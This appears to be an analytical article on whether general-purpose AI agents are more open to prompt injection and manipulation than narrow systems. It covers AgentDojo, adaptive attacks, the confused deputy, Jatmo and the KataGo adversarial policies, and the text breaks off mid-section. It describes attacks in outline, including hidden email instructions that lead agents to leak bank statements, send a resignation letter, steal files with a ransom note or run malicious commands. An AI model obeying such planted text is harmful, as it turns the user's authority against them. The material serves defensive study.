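# Are AI Agents That Work Across Open-Ended Tasks More Vulnerable to Manipulation and Attack?

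## What is being compared, and how vulnerability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a mail program, reads what comes back, and repeats this until it has done the task or reaches a limit. People use agents to browse the web, write code, book travel and answer mail, usually with the permissions of their own accounts. In doing these tasks, the agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom are trying to make it act against its user's interests.

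Security researchers disagree about whether an agent that works across open-ended tasks is easier to attack than a system with one fixed job. Some argue that breadth itself is the weakness. Others argue that narrow systems have never been safe either, or that an agent's permissions matter much more than whether it is broad or narrow. They disagree partly because "broad" and "vulnerable" can each refer to several different properties.

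### One hostile email, two systems

Suppose a user asks an assistant to handle the overnight mail, and one of the messages comes from an attacker. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into six steps, two of them optional. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch reference material from a database, and it may reason in writing about a plan. It then writes a tool call, here a request to list the unread messages. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces each next step, and the cycle repeats. The context now contains both the user's request and the attacker's text.

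A language model takes in commands and data through a single channel, whereas a conventional program can keep them separate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the software joins the system prompt, user request and tool results into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with only markers in the text to show where each part came from. The model is trained to follow instructions and is liable to follow them wherever they appear in the sequence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an inbox case in which the attacker's email contains false information that leads the agent to look up the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker.

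A spam filter that receives the same message is a narrow system, with one kind of input (an email) and two possible outputs (spam or not spam). The attacker can disguise the message until the filter lets it through. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has altered it on purpose, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The worst direct result here is a wrong label, since the filter has no way to look up a bank statement. The filter may well contain a language model, as an agent does, but it is still narrow because its job and permitted outputs are. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named automated spam detection among the places where instructions sent by email could take effect.

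### What "broad" can mean

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change in its environment), goal complexity and generality. They point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on where it runs and which tools developers attach to it. A slightly different list is more useful for questions about attack, and the mail agent differs from the spam filter on every item.

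The agent handles more kinds of task, which doesn't by itself give an attacker a new way in but does make misbehaviour harder to recognise. Anyone can list everything a spam filter is allowed to do, so an action outside that list is easy to spot, but when an agent forwards files for its user every week, forwarding one more to an attacker doesn't look obviously wrong.

It also reads more sources, and each additional one that strangers can write to enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can put something that the system will take in. Untrusted content is the usual term for anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written.

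An agent's tools limit what a successful attacker can do. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward bank statements to anyone. The length of a run also matters, because in a longer run the agent reads more items and makes more decisions, and text from an early step stays in the context while the agent works on later ones.

Last, tasks differ in how much the user leaves the agent to decide. OpenAI warns that hidden text can mislead a model more easily when the instruction is broad, such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", than when the user requests something specific. An open-ended task is one whose steps depend on what the agent finds, so nobody can fix them beforehand. Wang and colleagues call a closely related class "context-dependent" tasks, in which the agent has authority to act on what it observes, for example by following a configuration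 file. Telling the agent to ignore everything it reads would protect it but also prevent it from doing the task.

Whether a broad agent is more vulnerable therefore depends on which of these properties makes it broad. An agent that does twenty kinds of task but reads only files its user wrote gives strangers almost no way to attack it. A bot that only pays whatever invoices arrive by email can be attacked by anyone who emails it an invoice, and those invoices could empty an account. Commercial products tend to add all five kinds of breadth at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused the harm.

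### Kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do what its designers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's or operator's. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to drop its instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides it in content that the agent fetches for an honest user, as in the hostile email. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied the direct form on GPT-3, where simple handwritten inputs could replace an application's goal or extract its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form a few months later.

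Manipulation is the wider term, covering any steering of an agent against its user's interest through what the agent reads, including persuasion and false claims that contain no command. A shopping agent is manipulated whether a fake review or an injected command leads it to a bad product.

Injected commands and persuasion are hard to tell apart in practice. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. One successful message was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who asked for a confirmation to be sent and offered pizza and beer in return. It did not try to override anything. Genuine office mail is full of similar requests, so looking for "instructions" in incoming text is a poor way to find attacks.

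### Exposure, success and damage

"More vulnerable" can mean that a system meets more attacks, that each attack is more likely to work, or that a successful attack costs more. The three combine into an expected loss over some period:

expected loss = items read × share hostile × success rate × loss per success

The first two factors determine the exposure. In the inbox example, suppose the filter reads 3,000 messages in one month, and the agent reads the same messages plus 1,000 attachments and linked pages.

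| | Spam filter | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Share hostile | 1% | 1% |
| Success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Loss per success | $2 | $500 |
| Expected loss | $12 | $400 |

Attacks succeed against the agent a tenth as often as against the filter, but the agent's expected loss is 33 times as large. Its developers would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.06% to match the filter's expected loss of $12 through better resistance alone. They could get the same result by limiting the agent's powers until a successful attack cost the user $15. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which system is "more vulnerable" if one judges by success rate and the other by expected loss.

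The formula treats the share of hostile items as given, but attackers prefer profitable targets, so an agent with access to bank accounts will probably receive more hostile items than a spam filter does. An expected value also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one ruinous loss. Finally, measuring the success rate requires a definition of success. In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, an attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model then called the right tool with the right arguments. About 29,000 distinct messages triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences.

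### AgentDojo

Many experiments on agents use the AgentDojo test environment or one modelled on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail and calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have about 70 tools, 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, while working on the user's task, the agent comes across the attacker's text in a place where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

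Ordinary code then checks the simulated world to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the money went to the attacker. The designers avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no hostile side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The utility measures matter because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no user tasks.

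In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was perhaps unsurprising because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after they had begun following the injected instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's incompetence rather than its resistance to attack.

The 2024 models are out of date, but the environment is still in use. It has grown to more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. It is limited as a test of whether broader systems are more vulnerable, because it covers only tool-using agents, with no spam filter or other narrow system to compare them with. It also includes little open-ended work. Wang and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the prompt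 specifies in full.

A single success rate also averages over attacks that do very different amounts of harm. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2025, reports AgentDojo tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five attacker goals had an average success rate of 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. Data theft on that scale succeeded less often than average, but one success matters more than any number of harmless emails. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and very damaging. In such a case, multiplying the average success rate by the average loss gives the wrong expected loss. It is sounder to calculate the expected loss for each type of attack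 and add up the results.

### More than one attempt

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the table's invented success rate of 2% per attempt, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty. A rate that looks reassuring for a single email can therefore be alarming when the sender can automate emails to a list of recipients.

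The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share one fixed p, but real attempts don't meet these assumptions. When the CAISI team repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the formula predicts almost exactly 100%. The prediction is too high because 57% is an average over attacks with very different chances of success. Suppose half of all attacks have a 50% chance of working on each attempt and the other half never work. The average success rate is 25%, so the formula predicts 94% after ten attempts. The true figure is about 50%, and further attempts won't raise it above that.

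Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on jailbreaks. The formula held well for any single harmful request, but the average success rate over many requests rose much more slowly, because a small fraction of them had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a scaling law from the same idea. If the success chances of individual requests follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large. The exponent α is small when many requests have a success chance close to zero. At α = 0.5, an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut that share to a tenth.

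Attempts also influence one another. After a message fails, the sender can write a better one, which raises p, or a defender can notice the failure and block the sender, which lowers it. Some tests run the model at "temperature zero", which removes most of the randomness from its output, so a second try with the same text will mostly repeat the first result. Defenders face a worse case when a single email goes to ten thousand people who all use the same agent, because those ten thousand attempts may nearly all succeed or nearly all fail together.

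An attack's reported success rate depends on what the study counts as an attempt. Hofer and colleagues report that their strongest automated attack on GPT-5 had a success rate of about 5%, and that it succeeded at least once in four attempts in 30% of cases. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts cannot exceed 20%, whether or not the attempts are independent, so the two percentages must be based on different counts.

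### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the tester runs a fixed set of known hostile texts against the system and counts the successes. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves. In one common version, a program writes a batch of candidate texts, tries each on the defended system, scores the results, and repeats the process with variations on the best ones. The attacker may have full access to the model's internals ("white-box") or see only its answers ("black-box"). Either way, the attacker is deliberately searching for inputs that make the system fail, which distinguishes an attack from ordinary distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use.

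Testing with adaptive attacks instead of static ones can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is secure. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences changed the layout of the prompt, one by marking off the text that the model should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The CAISI team found a similar gap when it tested an agent with no added defence. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that human testers wrote for that particular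 model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while writing it.

These are close to worst cases. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, and an ordinary swindler may never make that much effort. The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues is closer to everyday conditions. Over five months, its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, knowing in general terms which defences they faced. Between the two phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Spam filters have faced this sort of contest for decades. A filter's success rate under those conditions and an agent's success rate on a fixed list of old attacks measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two systems.

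## The case that breadth makes agents more vulnerable

People who think broad agents are more vulnerable mostly argue from how agents work, not from measured attack success rates. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) define a general-purpose agent as one that automates a wide range of work, has powerful tools such as code execution, and handles data from untrusted third parties. They think reliable security guarantees for such agents are unlikely as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They are more hopeful about agents with a single application, which they think developers can secure by restricting what the agent may do after it reads untrusted data.

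This is a claim about guarantees, and it is compatible with a low attack success rate.

OpenAI, which sells general-purpose agents, accepts much of this argument. The agent mode of its Atlas browser lets a model view pages, click and type as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that such an agent's generality makes it useful but also broadens the risk, because hostile text can reach it through emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any other web page. The company compares prompt injection to scams and doesn't expect anyone ever to solve it fully.

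The argument is that breadth makes a weakness of language models harder to defend against. These models can't reliably tell commands from content, so an agent built on one may follow a command hidden in something it reads. Because the agent acts with its user's authority, an attacker can use that command to do whatever the user could do. The developers of a narrow system can limit the damage by listing the actions it may take, but nobody can write that list for an agent meant to handle any task. A broad agent also reads from many sources, and the defender has to protect all of them because an attacker needs only one that works.

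### Commands and content in one stream

Database software once had a similar problem. Many websites pasted visitors' input directly into SQL commands, so a visitor who typed SQL into a form could get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries fixed this. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

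In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C writes that language models lack the distinction databases make between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, but they are adding the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data. Natural language has no such grammar.

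Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, using the same table for the developer's instructions and for a stranger's email. Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess which of the two it came from. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

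½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.98 the guesser is wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the level of single tokens, since "the" gets the same numbers wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues add that finite training can't cover the endless ways of encoding the same message. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that a mere change of encoding will never alter a decision about, say, whether to call a tool.

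The proof is weaker than it sounds. Tool calls depend on representations deeper in the network, which also carry information about context, and the proof assumes the overlap in those representations without establishing it. The theorem also rules out only a model that never errs, so it allows one that errs once in a billion messages.

More importantly, narrow systems have this weakness too. David C's example of a vulnerable system is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, which is about as narrow as a language model application gets. The single stream explains why attackers can hijack language models at all, so the case that breadth makes agents more vulnerable has to come from the rest of the argument.

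Separating commands from data would not be enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still end up in the arguments of a tool call. An agent that ignored every instruction in an invoice could still pay the wrong account if the invoice listed the wrong account number.

### The confused deputy

The second part of the argument predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler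 overwrote it.

The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler getting some of its authority from the customer and some from the operators, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

A mail agent is in much the same position, because it acts with its user's authority while reading text from people who lack that authority. OpenAI describes an attack that its own automated testing found. The attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

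Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, an object that identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with the capability the customer supplied. This works because separate pieces of the compiler's code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. An agent's tool calls, however, all come from the same model, which has read everything in the context. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

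This argument is really about authority, since a bot that only pays invoices can also be a confused deputy. Breadth matters because an agent that may be asked to do any task needs the authority for all of them, including those it isn't currently doing. The Atlas agent, for example, had the authority to send a resignation letter when its task was to write an out-of-office reply.

### No short list of correct actions

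A standard defence against untrusted programs is to have separate software check every action against a set of rules. Pant and colleagues exempt such systems from their theorem because the model no longer makes the decision, but the rules are difficult to write.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google, uses the example of a tool that sends money to explain how breadth can make agents more vulnerable. Calling the tool is correct if the user has asked the agent to refund whoever paid them last week, but it is theft if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A rule written in advance has to either permit the tool, which leaves the summary task open to attack, or forbid it, which makes refunds impossible. Before the user makes a request, the agent's only known purpose is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to base a useful rule on.

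Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested the dilemma on a small scale in *Contextual Agent Security*. Their agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had access to files and email on a Linux computer. They gave it 20 tasks under four policies and planted an email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
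|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Rules written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

With no rules, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail into categories.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because every task required the agent to write something and a policy that banned all writing was bound to score zero. A sensible administrator would choose a policy somewhere between the two extremes. But this criticism doesn't apply to the forwarding example. Forwarding those messages is right if the user has told the agent to do whatever the urgent emails ask and wrong if the user wants the mail sorted, so no fixed rule about forwarding can get both cases right.

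Writing new rules for each request helps, but such rules fit some tasks badly. Tiffany and colleagues calculated what share of attacks their per-task policies would stop if the attacker had complete control of the agent. It was 93–95% on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer. The hardest requests are those that leave the instructions to someone else, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their rule-writer has trouble with these. It isn't allowed to read the email, which might be hostile, so it has to write the rules without information about which actions the email will call for.

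The part of the case that depends most directly on breadth is that agents given open-ended tasks meet situations their designers didn't foresee. For this reason, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, lists open-endedness as a source of risk separate from an agent's access to tools.

### One open route is enough

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the channels by which hostile text gets into a model: chat, email, web pages, retrieved documents, tool output, tool descriptions, images and audio, and messages from other agents. A broad agent may use all of them.

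Suppose an agent reads only email, and the chance that an attack by email succeeds in a given month is 1%. Its developers then add seven more channels, each with its own 1% risk. The formula for repeated attempts works for channels too, and puts the chance that at least one of the eight lets an attack through at

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

Because an attacker needs only one channel that works, the developers would have to cut the risk on each channel to about 0.13% to bring the overall risk back to 1%.

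This sum assumes that the channels are equally risky, that they fail independently, and that adding a channel doesn't change the risk of the others. The first assumption matters a great deal. If one channel has a 10% risk and the other seven have 0.1% each, the total is 10.6%, and removing those seven lowers it only to 10%. A narrow system that reads only the 10% channel would be at greater risk than the agent with eight channels at 1% each.

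Real channels differ widely in how often attacks through them succeed. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that attacks on a coding agent running GPT-5.4 succeeded up to 100% of the time when the text was placed in the prompt, but never more than 30% of the time when it was placed in a data file. In the 20 scenarios of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of success also fell roughly threefold with each turn the hostile text was delayed, over the first three turns, and no attack worked at the fourth or fifth. Some of that fall may have occurred because short tasks ended before the agent reached the text. Even so, the result counts against assuming that each additional step of a long run carries the same risk as the first.

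The assumption that the channels fail independently is also doubtful, because the same model reads all of them. Text that fools it in an email will probably fool it in a shared document. If the eight channels always failed together, the combined risk would stay at 1%.

But counting channels can understate the exposure, because an attacker can make one message turn up in many tasks. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a single long email repeated the hostile instructions under different topic headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. An assistant that answered questions on only one topic would have had fewer occasions to retrieve that email.

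By this arithmetic, adding a channel can't make an agent safer if everything else stays the same. How much danger it adds depends on the channel, so the number of channels is a poor guide to the total danger.

### Jatmo, a model that can do only one thing

The cleanest experiment in favour of narrowness comes from *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023). A newly trained "base" language model only continues text, and it needs a further round of training, called instruction tuning, to follow instructions. *Jatmo* proposed leaving that round out.

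Their method starts with a few hundred inputs for one task, such as sets of product reviews to summarise. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned model, generates the outputs. The developer then trains a base model on the pairs until it can summarise reviews without any instruction in its input. GPT-3.5-Turbo is open to attack, but this procedure gives it only harmless inputs.

Piet and colleagues built models, called Jatmo models, for seven tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. They attacked each with ten injections from a public contest and three they wrote for the task, placing each injection at the start, middle and end of the input. An attack counted as a success only if the model printed a particular word and nothing else. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average. Against the Jatmo models, two of 23,400 attempts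 succeeded. The Jatmo models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

The Jatmo models were protected because they had never learned to follow instructions, not because their task was narrow. GPT-3.5-Turbo was doing the same single task on the same inputs, and attackers still hijacked it. A company that makes a review summariser by prompting a general model therefore gets a narrow product without this protection.

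A later test supports that reading but suggests the method works less well than first estimated. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, used the Jatmo method to train three small open models to summarise beauty-product reviews. They then attacked the models with an adapted version of HOUYI, a program that mutates and recombines hostile texts, and the attacks succeeded 10%, 11% and 25% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same summaries, the attacks succeeded every time. Specialising a model that had already learned to follow instructions didn't help, as Piet and colleagues had predicted.

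Suri and McCrae suggest that the Jatmo models were vulnerable because base models learn some instruction-following from the tutorials and programming forums in their training data, and so respond to words like "append" or "rewrite". The rise in attack success from almost zero to 10–25% probably has other causes too, since the two tests used different models and Suri and McCrae counted an attack as successful if the target word came at the end of an otherwise normal answer.

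Models that wrote better summaries were also easier to hijack in this test. The evidence is weak because the test covered only four models, and especially because it measured quality by overlap with summaries that GPT-3.5 had written, which biases the scores in GPT-3.5's favor. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), a paper on work done in 2022, reports a similar pattern among GPT-3-generation models.

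Jatmo is of little use to an agent because it needs a separate model for each task, and Piet and colleagues left open how to make a general-purpose model secure. They also don't claim that Jatmo stops inputs that mislead a model without giving it instructions, so a fake review could still distort the summary. And a narrow model is no longer the only way to get low attack success rates. *SecPO* (2026) describes training a general instruction-following model against attacks, which cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 81.3% for the undefended model to 8.8%. That is slightly below the range that Suri and McCrae found for Jatmo models, although the attacks differed too much to rank the two defenses.

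### Possible attacks and actual rates

A sceptic can accept most of this and still object that it only shows what attackers could do. Neither an impossibility proof nor a story about a compiler shows how often attacks succeed. Attackers also may not be trying very hard. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not seen them adopt prompt injection to any significant extent.

The usual reply is that attackers search for the exceptions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that if a model keeps instructions and data apart only with some probability, an attacker can run an optimiser until it finds a text that gets through. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues are the standard evidence for this.

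OpenAI now carries out such searches on its own Atlas agent, using a language model it trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the text before producing a final version. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that human testers had missed. Outsiders would find such attacks harder to develop because they can't see the agent's reasoning. The search also helps the defender, since OpenAI uses each attack it finds to train the agent to resist.

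The measured rates of successful attacks are also not negligible. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromising the agent when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when fixed checks did.

These points are a good reason not to be reassured by a low score, but they don't show that broad agents do worse than narrow systems. An attacker can search for weaknesses in a spam filter just as well, and *INFUSE* includes no narrow systems for comparison. Supporters of this view can fairly claim that the developer of a narrow system has a fallback, because a short list of permitted actions may still limit the damage if the model fails.

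They also have a historical reason for not waiting for better data. SQL injection came to light in the 1990s, but David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few of those sites had protections. Safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches, and he fears a repeat as companies build language models into most of their software.

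The most drastic conclusion comes from AI Now, a research institute, which advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It thinks that having a human approve each step won't solve the problem. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted code base for security problems, and text planted in the code got the agents to run malicious commands. Checking one code base is a fairly narrow job, however, and the attack worked because the agents could run commands on the user's computer.

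## The case that narrow systems are no safer

People who reject the argument that breadth makes agents more vulnerable can grant that a narrow system gives attackers fewer places to put hostile input and less to steal. They deny that it resists attack any better in the places that remain. Giving a system one job limits the kind of input it accepts, but there may still be an enormous number of such inputs, and an attacker needs only one that the system gets wrong.

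A narrow system also cannot draw on information outside its task. Suppose a message advertises pills and ends with three paragraphs from the minutes of a parish council. A filter that has only learned which words are common in spam will count the minutes as evidence that the message is genuine. A model that can recognize the purpose of adverts and minutes might flag the combination as suspicious.

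This case rests on the claims that narrow systems often fail under attack and that broad knowledge helps a model recognise a trick. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Both claims concern how often attacks succeed, not how much is lost when one does.

### Classifiers, filters and a decoder

An image classifier takes a picture and picks a label from a fixed list, usually by calculating a score for each label. An attacker who knows how each pixel affects a score can change all the pixels slightly, each in the most harmful direction. If the score is just a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weight wᵢ on pixel i, then changing every pixel by at most ε can shift the score by as much as

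ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each extra pixel adds to the total, so in a large picture the shift can change the label even when ε is too small for a person to see. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that even state-of-the-art ones remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

A simple spam filter has the same problem. Suppose it gives every word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores above zero. A message that scores 6 will get through if the sender leaves the advert unchanged and adds 31 ordinary words with a weight of −0.2 each, perhaps in small print at the bottom. Malware authors can try the same trick by padding a malicious program with material from harmless ones.

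*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a system with an even narrower job. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a decoder infers which error occurred from a pattern of check measurements. An attacking program trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against the decoder 91.2% of the time. Retraining the decoder on such attacks cut that rate to 16.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on the original weak point dropped by 96%, but the attacking program found another weak point, which accounted for most of the remaining successes.

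A quantum decoder has almost no exposure to attack, regardless of how often an attack would succeed, because strangers don't send it messages. A spam filter is also a narrow system, but it is about as exposed as a system can be because it processes messages from strangers.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The most thorough demonstration comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and Go is inherently competitive. An opponent can affect KataGo only by placing a stone or passing, but those few options still lead to about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

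KataGo's neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo tries out lines of play and runs the network on the resulting positions. Its search effort is measured in "visits", the number of positions it examines for each move. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself.

Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program, the adversary, much the same design as KataGo but trained it differently. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore had to be able to run the network on any position they chose, but they didn't need to see its weights. The adversary started with random settings and would have lost almost every game against KataGo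 at full strength, so they trained it against early, weaker versions first and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. The adversary's network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge these positions. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost every test game.

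They repeated the procedure on the patched program and found a different attack, which they called cyclic. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then gradually encircles the ring and captures all of it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring with moves that someone who has played for a few months might find. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

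Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo find the right move in many of the positions the researchers examined. But when they gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

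The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, explained the weakness in an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, players can tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent holds. This works for ordinary groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are very rare in the games KataGo learned from, so the network misjudges them by applying what it learned from ordinary groups. Wu said that people can find these shapes confusing too, but that they usually understand the idea soon after someone explains it.

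People can also carry out the attack themselves. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the same public server, without help from any program. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several other top Go programs.

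### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developers had never tried to make it resist attacks like this, which might be the only reason it lost. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three possible defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

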